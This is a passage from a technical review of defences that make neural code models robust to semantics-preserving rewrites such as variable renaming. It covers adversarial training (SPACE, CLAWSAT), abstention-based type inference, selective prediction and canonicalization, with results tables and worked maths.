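| Gradient shifts on all tokens | 64.45% | 52.36% | 73.53% |
| Random shifts on identifiers | 65.08% | 50.27% | 69.54% |
| SPACE | 66.12% | 44.32% | 65.89% |

SPACE helped against real renaming and had the highest clean accuracy. Random shifts on identifiers produced 45% of its improvement against MHM and 67% against ALERT. Much of the benefit therefore came from adding noise to identifiers consistently, and the rest came from searching for the worst direction.

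The protection is still modest. Combining clean accuracy with ALERT's success rate gives a robust accuracy of about 15% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23% after SPACE, while random guessing would be right about half the time. Stronger attacks may lower these figures. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports an attack that succeeded 84.1% of the time against an undefended GraphCodeBERT trained to identify a program's author, compared with 61.5% for ALERT and 59.8% for CARROT.

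SPACE looked better on code search, where the model must find the program that matches an English query. Li and colleagues scored this by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. They rewrote the test programs with three of the most damaging transformations from the 2020 k-adversary experiments. The rewrites lowered GraphCodeBERT's average score over six languages from 71.3 to 64.7 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 72.4 to 70.3 with SPACE. This was an easier test than ALERT, because every model faced the same rewrites rather than ones aimed at its own weaknesses.

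### Adversarial rewrites during pre-training

SPACE acts only during fine-tuning. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, started earlier, with contrastive pre-training. This kind of training needs no labels. The encoder turns each program into a vector, and the loss rewards it for giving two versions of the same program similar vectors and different programs dissimilar ones. For a pair with vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, the loss is

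$$\ell=-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/T)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $k$ runs over the other vectors in the batch, and $T$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar vectors.

An earlier method, ContraCode, made the second version of each program with random rewrites. CLAW, the pre-training half of CLAWSAT, adds a third version that an attacker chooses:

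$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w;x,x_{\text{rand}})+\ell(w;x_{\text{rand}},x_{\text{adv}})\big]\quad\text{where}\quad x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{x'}\ \ell(w;x,x').$$

The problem has two levels, which alternate on every batch. At the lower level, the attacker looks for the rewrite $x_{\text{adv}}$ whose vector is least like that of the original program $x$. It targets the vector rather than a particular answer because there are no labels yet. It picks a random place in the program for a new name or an inserted statement, and uses gradients to choose the word to put there. At the upper level, the trainer adjusts the weights $w$ to bring the vectors of all three versions together.

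For each of 100 test programs, Jia and colleagues found the training program with the most similar vector before and after an attack. This nearest neighbour stayed the same for 68% of programs with CLAW and 57% with ContraCode. In one example, an attack changed a parameter's name to `edges`. ContraCode then matched the program to one with a different function, while CLAW still matched it to the original neighbour.

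Fine-tuning can undo this benefit because it changes the encoder's weights. When Jia and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the part that writes summaries of Python functions, CLAW scored 19.1 under attack and ContraCode 15.5. With standard fine-tuning of the whole network, the gap shrank to one point. Staggered adversarial training (SAT), the other half of CLAWSAT, is meant to preserve more of what the encoder learned. SAT trains for a full pass on the original programs, then attacks the resulting network and trains for a pass on the rewritten programs. The attacks can come after every pass on the original programs or only after every few. Jia and colleagues found that attacking after every pass worked better than mixing attacks into every batch.

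The table gives F1 on original programs and, after the slash, F1 under an attack that changes one place in the program. "Adversarial" means the trainer attacked every batch during fine-tuning.

| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Python summaries | Java summaries | Python completion | Java clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary | 33.3 / 26.2 | 38.4 / 29.9 | 56.7 / 53.9 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
| None, adversarial | 33.0 / 32.2 | 37.8 / 34.9 | 55.4 / 55.3 | 66.1 / 65.8 |
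| ContraCode, ordinary | 36.3 / 29.0 | 41.4 / 33.0 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 69.3 / 68.9 |
| ContraCode, staggered | 41.0 / 39.8 | 41.3 / 38.1 | 58.0 / 57.0 | 69.5 / 69.1 |
| CLAW, ordinary | 36.6 / 30.0 | 41.2 / 33.5 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 69.6 / 69.0 |
| CLAW, adversarial | 33.0 / 32.7 | 38.9 / 36.1 | 57.4 / 57.1 | 69.4 / 69.0 |
| CLAWSAT | 42.1 / 40.7 | 41.8 / 38.8 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 69.7 / 69.3 |

CLAWSAT had the best score in every column, but most of its gain came from the staggered schedule. On Python summaries, adding the schedule to ContraCode raised F1 under attack by 10.8 points, and replacing ContraCode's pre-training with CLAW's added another 0.9. CLAWSAT also outperformed ordinary ContraCode under stronger attacks, scoring 38.1 compared with 25.1 when the attacker changed five places.

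These encoders were two-layer LSTMs that Jia and colleagues pre-trained themselves. With a six-layer transformer, the kind of network CodeBERT uses, CLAWSAT scored 35.5 under attack on Python summaries and ContraCode scored 32.9. This 2.7-point gain is much smaller than the 11.7-point gain with the LSTM, so the largest figures in the table are a poor guide to how much the method would help CodeBERT.

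### Why train on the worst rewrite?

Adversarial training came to code from image recognition, which raises the question of whether it still has a mathematical justification when the permitted changes are discrete. If the set $Q$ of rewrites is finite, part of the answer is elementary. Write $\varphi(w)$ for the worst-case loss on a program, the inner maximum of the min-max objective, and suppose that a single rewrite $q^*$ gives the highest loss at the current weights. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights, a small enough change to them leaves $q^*$ as the worst rewrite, because every other rewrite starts some distance below it. In that neighbourhood $\varphi$ is simply the loss on $q^*$, so

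$$\nabla\varphi(w)=\nabla_w L(w,q^*(x),y).$$

A small enough training step on the worst rewrite therefore reduces the worst-case loss. This is a simple case of Danskin's theorem. This argument assumes that the attack finds $q^*$, which no practical search guarantees. It also does not show that training will reach a robust network, or that robustness on the training programs will extend to new ones.

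Gao and Wang (2023), in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, developed a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against semantics-preserving transformations and used it to motivate a simple training method. They report that the method improved the robustness of every model they tested by the widest margin, both against earlier attacks and against a stronger one they designed. Their theory justifies the training procedure but does not certify the trained models, so the evidence that these models are robust still comes from testing them against attacks.

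Many studies of pre-trained encoders attack the trained model once, as Zhang and colleagues did with MHM, instead of repeating the attack as the weights change. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they then train the same model for a few more passes on the programs that fooled it, rather than starting again. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, which has a decoder as well as an encoder. The tasks were identifying a program's author, detecting clones, classifying programs and detecting vulnerabilities.

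Before the extra training, ALERT succeeded 49.0% of the time on average. Afterwards, test examples that ALERT had generated against the original models succeeded 21.6% of the time. But when Wen and colleagues ran ALERT again on the retrained models, it succeeded 38.9% of the time, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared once the attacker could respond to the new weights. These fresh ALERT attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time on clone detection and 60.6% on vulnerability detection. Across seven search methods, fresh attacks succeeded 37.1% of the time on average.

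### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust training may lower accuracy by discouraging a model from relying on names. Programmers usually choose names that describe what their code does, so a model that relies on them will often be right. But an attacker can change the names at will, as long as the program's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that names indicate the correct answer in 90% of programs, and that the structure a network can recognise does so in 80%. A network that follows the names has a clean accuracy of 90%, but its robust accuracy is zero if the attacker can always find a misleading name. A network that follows the structure scores 80% on both. Adversarial training pushes a network from the first strategy towards the second, which in this example lowers clean accuracy by 10 points.

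The best possible predictor that can use names is at least as accurate on ordinary code as the best one that must ignore them. Jia and colleagues cite theoretical work on a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but note that this work mainly concerns supervised learning and images.

Real networks are not the best possible predictors, though, because they learn from limited data and may rely on names that go with an answer only in the training set. Discouraging that reliance can make a network more accurate on new programs, even without an attacker. Whether robust training helps or hurts clean accuracy therefore depends on how much of what the network learned from names was real evidence and how much was coincidence.

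The task should matter too. Whether a C function is vulnerable depends on what it does, so names are only a shortcut to the answer, but the person who wrote a summary probably used some of the same words as the code. Li and colleagues ran into this overlap when they tested SPACE on questions about programs. Some answers contained identifiers, so they had to rename those in the questions and answers as well as in the code.

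Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean inputs in some experiments and raised it in others. In Jia and colleagues' tests, attacking every batch during training lowered clean F1 on all four tasks, with or without CLAW pre-training. After CLAW, F1 fell by 3.6 points on Python summaries and 2.4 on Java summaries, but only 0.2 each on completion and clone detection, which fits the idea that names matter more for summaries. Without pre-training, F1 fell less on summaries (0.3 and 0.6 points) than on completion and clone detection (more than a point). Adversarial training also lowered code2vec's clean score in Yefet and colleagues' experiments, while the sketch-based method of 2020 raised seq2seq's.

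SPACE raised clean accuracy on defect detection by 3.9 points for CodeBERT and 2.1 for GraphCodeBERT, and also improved average scores on code search. CLAWSAT raised clean F1 over ContraCode by 5.8 points on Python summaries, but by only 0.4 to 1.1 on the other tasks. Wen and colleagues report accuracy gains of 2.3 to 22.2 points after adversarial fine-tuning, but they describe the test cases for these figures as adversarial examples made against the original models, so the gains don't show that accuracy on ordinary code rose.

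### Does added data explain the gains?

The rewrites may have raised accuracy for seq2seq by acting as extra data, and the same could be true of the encoders. Li and colleagues tested this for SPACE by training on real rewritten programs, with as many versions of each program as SPACE uses. Clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points for CodeBERT and fell by 0.6 for GraphCodeBERT, so added rewrites account for at most a small part of SPACE's gains. Random shifts on identifiers helped more, raising accuracy by 2.5 points for CodeBERT and 1.0 for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 3.9 and 2.1 for SPACE. Noise in the identifiers probably helps because it makes the network less likely to memorise exact names.

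The smaller differences are uncertain. Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once. With 2,700 test programs, an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the fall of 0.6 points could easily be chance. CodeBERT's rise of 3.9 points is less likely to be chance, although another training run might have given a different figure.

CLAWSAT's gains are measured more precisely, since Jia and colleagues averaged five runs that differed by only a few tenths of a point. The cause of the gains is less clear, because training follows each full pass through the original programs with a staggered pass through the rewritten ones, which gives the network additional updates as well as a different schedule. Jia and colleagues don't report an experiment with random rewrites on the same schedule, which would separate the effect of the attack from that of the extra training. On Python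 summaries, the clean gain over ContraCode was 5.8 points with the LSTM but only 1.5 with the transformer, so the LSTM may have had more room to improve.

### The cost in computation

SPACE needs three forward and backward passes per update, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning. Training therefore takes roughly three times as long, similar to the slowdown that Yefet and colleagues measured for code2vec. CLAWSAT's best schedule still attacks every batch once per epoch, so it reorders the work but saves little of it. Attacking less often would take less compute, but it produced less robust models.

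Methods that search over real programs can take far longer. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) describes an attack that takes minutes to produce one adversarial example. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of changes and concentrates on the promising ones. Even at one minute per example, a single pass over CARROT's 41,581 training programs would take 29 days on one processor. Much of this search also runs on ordinary processors, so the graphics processors that train the network would sit idle until the examples were ready. The attacks that come closest to the true worst case are therefore the hardest to use in training, and most robust encoders have been trained against weaker ones.

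## Does it help to let the model abstain?

In adversarial training, a network must learn to give the right answer for every rewrite of every program, including programs it gets wrong in their original form. Bielik and Vechev relax this requirement by letting the model abstain. The model must be correct under every rewrite of the programs it answers, but on the rest it only has to avoid a wrong answer, which they argue is easier to learn. Abstaining suits their task, inferring types in JavaScript and TypeScript, because no algorithm can always determine an expression's type from the program text.

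Bielik and Vechev give the example of a short function with parameters `hex` and `radix`. It uses `substring` to drop the first character of `hex` and passes the rest to `parseInt`, which turns text into a number. The function has 12 positions whose type a model could predict. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident predicts five of them, including the result of `parseInt`, and abstains on both parameters. But when `hex` is renamed to `color`, the model wrongly labels `color` a number and the result of `substring` a boolean, each with 90% confidence. Abstaining doesn't protect a model if an attacker can raise its confidence, so Bielik and Vechev combine it with adversarial training and a smaller input.

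### A loss with a safe option

The abstention method comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, who developed it for image classifiers. The network gets one extra output, "abstain", and its probabilities for all the labels and for abstaining add up to 1. If $i$ is the correct label, the loss is

$$\ell=-\log(p_i\,o_i+p_{\text{abstain}})$$

where $p_i$ is the probability on the correct label and $o_i$ is a weight chosen by the trainer. In practice every label has the same weight, $o$. Liu and colleagues explain the formula as a bet on a horse race. A gambler divides a stake of 1 among the horses and keeps part of it back. Money on the winner pays $o$ times the bet, money on the losers is gone, and the part kept back is safe. The expression inside the logarithm is what the gambler holds after the race.

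Suppose the network gives `number` a probability of 0.6, `string` 0.1 and abstaining 0.3. The table shows its loss for three values of $o$, using natural logarithms. Lower is better, and the loss can be negative.

| Weight $o$ | Loss if `number` is correct | Loss if `string` is correct | Loss from abstaining completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1.74 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.41 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0 |

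With $o=9$, this guess is better than abstaining even when its favoured label, `number`, is wrong, because the payoff on the small bet on `string` is so large. With $o=2$, it is better than abstaining only when `number` is correct. With $o=1$, it is worse than abstaining either way.

The weight $o$ therefore sets how likely a label must be before the network should answer. If the most likely label is correct with probability $q$, moving a little probability from "abstain" to that label lowers the expected loss only when $q\,o>1$, so complete abstention is optimal when $q\le 1/o$. Bielik and Vechev use nine labels: four basic types, four types of function, and a catch-all. At $o=9$ the network should answer once one label is more than 11% likely, and at $o=2$ the threshold rises to 50%.

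At $o=1$, predicting a label can never give a lower loss than abstaining. The loss becomes $-\log(p_i+p_{\text{abstain}})$, which cannot fall below zero because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. A network that puts all its probability on abstaining reaches zero on every program without learning anything about types. A network that always gave the correct label with certainty would also reach zero, but that is much harder to learn.

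Liu and colleagues saw this collapse on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where networks trained from the start with $o$ below 6.3 learned only to abstain. They avoided it by training with the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data. Bielik and Vechev instead start with $o$ equal to the number of labels, which discourages abstention, and gradually lower it to 1. With $o=1$, the loss depends only on the probability the network gives to wrong labels. By then, this probability is already near zero on easy programs, so training changes the network's answers there very little. On harder programs, training can still reduce the loss by moving probability from wrong labels to "abstain". If the target accuracy is below 100%, they stop lowering $o$ slightly above 1, just before the network abstains on everything.

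After training, the model answers only if $1-p_{\text{abstain}}$ reaches a threshold $h$. The trainer sets $h$ to reach a chosen accuracy on the answered programs. Raising $h$ makes the model abstain more often, without retraining.

### Removing parts of the program the prediction doesn't need

Bielik and Vechev blame the weakness of ordinary adversarial training on the size of the input. A network that reads a whole file may change its prediction about one expression because of a change hundreds of lines away. For `parseInt(...)`, knowing that the expression calls `parseInt` with two arguments is enough to predict its type. If nothing else in the program can influence the prediction, renaming the variable `hex` cannot change it.

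Their graph networks make this kind of restriction possible. Such a network passes information between the nodes of the program graph along its edges, so a node can influence a prediction only if a path leads from it to the predicted node. The method looks for a set $\alpha$ of edge kinds to keep that makes the graphs as small as possible while leaving the loss almost unchanged:

$$\min_{\alpha}\sum_{(x,y)}|\alpha(x)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{(x,y)}L(f(x),y)\approx\sum_{(x,y)}L(f(\alpha(x)),y).$$

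Here $f$ is the network, $\alpha(x)$ is the graph of program $x$ after the deletions, and $|\alpha(x)|$ is the number of edges left. An edge's kind consists of its own type and the syntactic types of the two nodes it joins. The method keeps or deletes all edges of a kind together. If it used the whole program to decide whether to keep each edge, an attacker could change which edges survived by editing distant code, and the prediction would again depend on the whole program.

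To find out which nodes matter, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each node's embedding. It adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components and scales the totals into scores that sum to 1 over the program. A small change to a high-scoring node's embedding would affect the loss strongly.

The method then chooses the edges by solving a minimum-cost flow problem. Each node $v$ whose score $a_v$ exceeds a cutoff sends out $\lfloor 100\,a_v\rfloor$ units of flow, and the predicted node receives all of it. Flow travels only along edges, and whatever enters an intermediate node must leave it. A capacity $c_k$ limits the flow on every edge of kind $k$, and the solver minimises $\sum_k c_k$. Kinds that end up with zero capacity carry no flow in any program, so the method deletes them.

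In one of Bielik and Vechev's examples, the model predicts the type of node 1. Node 6 has a score of 0.7 and node 1 has 0.3. Node 1 needs no path to itself, so the only flow is 70 units from node 6 through node 3 to node 1. The solver gives a capacity of 70 to the two kinds of edge on this route. Deleting the other kinds cuts node 1 off from the subtree below node 2. One unnecessary edge, between nodes 5 and 2, remains because it is the same kind as the edge from node 3 to node 1.

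The capacities apply to all the training programs at once. If one program needs 70 units for a kind of edge, every other program can also send up to 70 units along edges of that kind without increasing the objective, so the solver tends to reuse a few kinds. Although the solver has to handle all the programs together, it took less than a second in every experiment. Reducing the graphs can change the loss even if every important node keeps a path, so the network continues training on the reduced graphs.

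Abstention allows much smaller graphs. A model that had to answer every question would need the edges that matter for the hardest ones, so the condition on the loss would force the method to keep most of the graph.

### A chain of specialised models

The full procedure trains several models in sequence:

1. Train a network with the abstention loss on the original programs.
2. Score the nodes, solve the flow problem and delete the unneeded edges.
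3. Continue training on the reduced graphs, now with adversarial rewrites.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graphs stop shrinking, then set the threshold $h$ for the target accuracy.
5. Write the types of the answered positions into the programs, remove those positions from the training set, and train the next model on the rest.

The procedure stops when a new model makes no predictions. In the example, one model predicts that `parseInt(...)` is a number and adds this type to the program. For the assignment `v = parseInt(...)`, the next model can then use the simple rule that `v` has the same type as the right-hand side, which requires no information about `parseInt`. Each model also has its own reduced graph, which helps because different predictions need different information. For example, a model can predict the type of the call without its arguments, but it needs the second argument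 to predict that argument's type.

Later models in the chain rely on the types that earlier ones predicted, so an early mistake could spread. This is one reason to begin with a target accuracy of 100%. Bielik and Vechev add a final model that never abstains, so every position gets a prediction, and this model can use all the types already filled in.

The attack used in adversarial training tries 20 random rewrites of the program for each prediction on every pass through the data. For each rewrite, it picks a probability at random and changes each eligible position with that probability. It doesn't use gradients, but it skips positions with no path to the prediction, so the smaller graphs also make the search easier.

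The method is slow to train because its models have to be trained one after another, so a chain of ten takes about ten times as long as one. According to the notes that Bielik and Vechev published with their code, an undefended LSTM takes about two minutes to train on one graphics card, and the full method takes several hours.

### Results on type inference

The dataset contains 3,000 programs, split equally between training, validation and testing. Each program has many positions with a type to predict, so the test programs contain 121,153 samples. To measure robustness, Bielik and Vechev tried 1,000 rounds of renaming on each sample and another 300 that combined renaming with structural changes. They applied the full method to two of the five networks, GGNN (a gated graph neural network) and GNT (a version of the transformer that works on graphs). The table gives accuracy on the original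 programs, followed by robustness after the slash. The figures come from the published version of the paper, which revised the robustness figures from an earlier version.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training alone | Full method, no abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 / 44.9 | 87.5 / 51.9 | – |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 / 52.4 | 87.1 / 55.1 | – |
| GCN | 82.6 / 49.1 | 81.9 / 49.3 | – |
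| GNT | 89.3 / 47.4 | 88.3 / 50.0 | 86.6 / 62.3 |
| GGNN | 86.7 / 52.1 | 86.1 / 57.9 | 87.7 / 67.0 |

None of these models abstains in the end, so robustness here is ordinary robust accuracy. Adversarial training alone raised it by 0.2 to 7.0 points. The smallest gains may be noise, since GCN's robustness varied with a standard deviation of 3.1 points across three runs. The full method added another 12.3 points for GNT and 9.1 for GGNN. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered GNT's accuracy by 2.7 points and raised GGNN's by a point.

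In the final GGNN evaluation, the model labelled 22,033 of 25,120 samples correctly before the attack, and the attack broke 5,214 (24%) of these. For the undefended GGNN, it broke about 40% of the samples first labelled correctly. The improvement is substantial, but we can't tell how much of it came from abstention, because the full method also deletes edges and trains a chain of models, and Bielik and Vechev don't report results with one of these parts removed.

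The mix of labels also makes the robustness figures less impressive than they look. In the validation programs, 138,736 of 223,912 samples (62%) have the catch-all label. A model that always predicted this label would be right on 62% of them, and no rewrite of the code could change its prediction. If the test programs have a similar mix, this model would match GNT's robustness under the full method, come within about five points of GGNN's, and beat every network trained with adversarial training alone. The trained models are far more accurate on ordinary code, but the baseline for robust accuracy on this dataset is about 62%, and the undefended networks were below it.

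### Counting abstention as success

When Bielik and Vechev set the target accuracy to 100% and let a chain of models abstain, the chain answered about 30% of samples. A single model would have answered only 17–20%. Counting abstentions as successes, robustness was 99.98% for GNT with a chain of seven models and 99.01% for GGNN with eight.

Bielik and Vechev also report that GNT was correct on 29.3% of the original samples, and that 90.0% of those stayed correct under every change tried. On the other 10.0%, at least one change made it abstain, but none made it give a wrong answer. GNT was therefore reliably correct on about 26% of all samples. The table applies the same calculation to the other models.

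| Model | Correct under every tried change | Some change produces a wrong answer | Never wrong, but abstains at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNT, may abstain | 26.4% | 0.02% | 73.6% |
| GGNN, may abstain | 23.1% | 1.0% | 75.9% |
| GNT, always answers | 62.3% | 37.7% | 0% |
| GGNN, always answers | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Abstention thus cut the number of correct answers that survive an attack by more than half, but it also removed nearly all the wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, and every program is under attack, the GNT chain that abstains is better when $c$ exceeds about 0.95. On unmodified code, where the GNT that always answers is right 86.6% of the time, $c$ must exceed about 4.3. Abstention on this scale makes sense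 where attacks are common or a wrong answer is much worse than none.

An attacker may also be satisfied with making the model abstain. At least one rewrite made GNT abstain on 10% of the samples it had answered correctly, and GGNN on about 24%. A missing type annotation is a small inconvenience, but if a vulnerability detector abstained and nobody reviewed the code, the attacker would have evaded detection.

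A model can also abstain on a program but give a wrong answer on a rewritten version of it. Most of GGNN's failures were on programs where it had abstained on the original. For 1.46% of these programs, at least one rewrite led it to give a wrong answer. A model that can abstain therefore has to keep both its confidence and its label stable when a program is rewritten.

The samples that the chain answers may also be the easiest ones. Bielik and Vechev's task includes predicting the types of constants, and the type of `16`, for example, is obvious from the text. Constants appear to make up 29,204 of the samples in their validation log, about 13% of the total, and an undefended LSTM got all but seven of them right after a single pass through the training data. The published tables don't compare the chain with an ordinary network that answers only the 30% of samples on which it is most confident,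 under the same attack, so they don't show how much of the 99.98% came from robust training and how much from answering only easy samples.

All the robustness figures also depend on random search. Bielik and Vechev point out that some of the reduced graphs are small enough to check every valid renaming, but their reported results come from a limited number of attempts. An attacker who used gradients to both lower $p_{\text{abstain}}$ and raise the probability of a wrong label might find failures that 1,300 random attempts missed.

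### Later work on selective prediction

Researchers have since studied abstention for code models under the name selective prediction, mostly to catch a model's ordinary mistakes. An exception is Bui and Yu (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, who wanted models to reject programs unlike their training data. A classifier trained on 104 programming problems has to assign every program to one of the 104, even a program that solves none of them. Bui and Yu compute a score called energy from the network's raw outputs $f_i(x)$:

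$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant. They train the network to give low energy to programs from its own task and high energy to unrelated code, which needs no labels. The model can then abstain when the energy is too high. They also tested the networks on semantically equivalent rewrites and report greater resistance. However, their measure was the share of predictions that changed, which doesn't show whether the energy score would have flagged the rewritten programs that fooled the model.

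Most recent work on abstention doesn't involve an attacker. In *When to Answer and When to Defer*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) propose training classifiers with a separate abstention output or an extra "reject" label, and sending the rejected programs to conventional analysis tools. In preliminary tests on defect prediction, adjusting the confidence of two language models after training, each with about seven billion parameters, made them right more than 90% of the time when they answered 80% of the questions. Rathnasuriya and Yang leave robustness testing to future work.

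Even on unmodified code, a model's confidence is a weak guide to whether its prediction is correct. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 13 uncertainty measures on seven models for defect prediction and vulnerability detection. They scored each measure by the model's accuracy on the programs the measure keeps, averaged over all rejection rates. CodeBERT was 63.3% accurate on vulnerability detection, so rejecting programs at random would score about 0.63, and rejecting every wrong answer before any right one would score about 0.92. Several measures scored about 0.75, less than half of the possible improvement over random rejection.

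They also tried calibrating the confidence scores, which means adjusting them so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For one measure on CodeBERT, calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the selection score stayed at about 0.75. A calibration that raises or lowers scores without changing their order cannot change which programs the model rejects first. If an attacker has made a wrong answer look more certain than the right ones, this kind of calibration will still rank it above them.

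For models that write code, researchers usually measure uncertainty by comparing several generated programs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) proposes abstaining when the programs differ too much in meaning. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) compares programs from different models, which catches some errors that a single model makes consistently. Telling a model that it may abstain works less well. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) prompted models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", but the models still tended to produce programs, including wrong ones.

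Some of these methods come with a statistical guarantee. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) limits the share of wrong programs among those the model returns. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write 64 programs and 64 tests for each task, then group the programs that behave alike on the tests. One version of their method abstains if no group is large enough. They choose the cutoff using tasks with known tests, so that, with 90% confidence, the risk of accepting a task and then failing it in three attempts stays below 20%. To meet this limit on one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to abstain on about 30% of tasks with their method, and on more than 80% with a rule based on the probability the model assigned to its own text.

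Zhou and colleagues do not use recall (the share of unsolvable tasks that the model refuses) as a main measure, because a model can raise it by refusing nearly everything. A robustness score that counts abstentions as successes has the same problem.

Both guarantees assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the cutoff. An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption, and even a change of benchmark can matter. When Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff on one benchmark and tested on another, most results held up well. But for Qwen2.5-Coder, only 40.6% of refusals were justified, compared with 73.3% when both sets of tasks came from the same benchmark.

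The closest recent test of confidence under renaming is by Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*. They replaced the names in short programs with misleading ones and asked open models with up to eight billion parameters to predict what the programs return. When the new names were close in meaning to the old ones, accuracy rose with confidence over the middle of the range, from about 38% to 42%. When the names were most misleading, accuracy peaked at about 55% at fairly low confidence and then fell to about 33% as confidence rose, so raising the confidence threshold for answering within that range would have kept the less accurate answers.

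Compared with uninformative names, misleading ones raised the models' confidence in wrong answers on 24 of 50 tasks and lowered it on 26, so the renaming did not simply make the models overconfident. Le and colleagues used the same misleading names for every model and did not test an abstention rule. An attacker who chose names to fool a particular model and pass its confidence threshold could do more damage. For example, the wrong labels in the code2vec attacks would have passed almost any threshold.

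## Can a model be made indifferent to names by construction?

Adversarial training and abstention both leave the programmer's names in the input, so an attacker can keep looking for more damaging ones. If the names never reach the network, the attacker gains nothing by changing them. The simplest way to keep them out is canonicalization, which rewrites every program in a standard form before it is passed to the network. For example, a preprocessing step $c$ can replace the first variable in a program with `VAR1` wherever it occurs, the second with `VAR2`, and so on.

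The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let $r$ be any renaming that keeps different variables distinct. It changes the spelling of the variables but not their positions, so the $i$-th variable to appear in $r(x)$ is also the $i$-th to appear in $x$, and both get the same placeholder. Therefore

$$c(r(x))=c(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(c(r(x)))=f(c(x))$$

for every network $f$. For example, `if (x > 0) y = false` and `if (done > 0) flag = false` both become `if (VAR1 > 0) VAR2 = false`. The network receives the same input twice, so it gives the same answer twice.

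A model that is indifferent to names by construction is certified against renaming for every program, with no limit on the number of renamed variables and no probability of error. The certificate guarantees that renaming won't change the model's answer, but not that the answer is right. Robust accuracy against an attacker who can only rename variables therefore equals clean accuracy. The drawback is any clean accuracy the model loses by not using names.

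The preprocessing step has to give each variable its own placeholder, even when two variables share a name. For example, two loops may each declare their own `i`. If the step gave both variables the same placeholder, an attacker could change the preprocessed program by renaming one of them to `j`.

### Changes that standard names do not absorb

Numbering variables by order of appearance is fragile when the attacker can also add code. Suppose the attacker puts an unused declaration, `int t = 0;`, in front of the example. The new variable becomes `VAR1`, and the original line becomes `if (VAR2 > 0) VAR3 = false`. The insertion changes every variable name in that line, which would have stayed the same with ordinary names. The attacker can shift the numbers further by adding more declarations.

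The preprocessing step could delete unused declarations before numbering the variables, which would deal with this case. But it can't remove all dead code because, as Yefet and colleagues point out, detecting unreachable code is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. A perfect canonicalizer, which would map two programs to the same form exactly when they behaved alike, is also impossible, because comparing those forms would decide whether any two programs are equivalent, another undecidable problem.

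Canonicalizers also tend to leave some names in place. A tool that processes only one function may be unable to determine whether a field or a called function belongs to the project, where an attacker could rename it, or to an outside library. Library names are often worth keeping (`parseInt`, for example, reveals the type of its result), but an attacker can hide a library call inside a new function with a misleading name. These gaps matter because, in the k-adversary experiments, misleading field names and printed strings hurt seq2seq more than misleading local variable names did.

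### Hiding variable names from code2vec

Yefet and colleagues tested a cruder form of the idea on code2vec by replacing every variable with the same symbol, `UNK` (for "unknown"), either only when testing an already trained network or in both training and testing. The table compares both defences with the team's adversarial training under the non-targeted renaming attack.

| Defence | F1 on ordinary code | Correct labels that survived the attack |
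|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% |
| Names hidden in testing only | 80.0 | 100% |
| Names hidden in training and testing | 90.4 | 100% |

Hiding names throughout lowered the score on ordinary code by 4.6 points more than adversarial training did, but it blocked the attack completely. The drop may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because all the scores come from programs that the undefended network labelled correctly, which excludes any program that only the network without names got right.

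A network trained with names and tested without them performs worse both because the input is unfamiliar and because information is missing. Retraining without names removes the unfamiliarity, which explains the 10-point gap between the last two rows. The remaining loss is closer to what the names contributed.

Yefet and colleagues also report 100% robustness to their attack that adds an unused variable. Hiding the variable's name means the attacker can't choose it, but the declaration stays in the input as `int UNK;`. The construction therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer if an attacker adds many declarations or other kinds of statement. It also hides only variable names, so an attacker can still use the names of called methods and the contents of strings.

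### Numbered and random placeholders

Replacing every variable name with the same `UNK` symbol also removes the information about which uses belong to the same variable. In the sorting method from the code2vec attacks, `array[j] > array[j+1]` becomes `UNK[UNK] > UNK[UNK+1]`, which no longer shows that both sides read from the same array. Numbered placeholders keep this information, which some tasks depend on.

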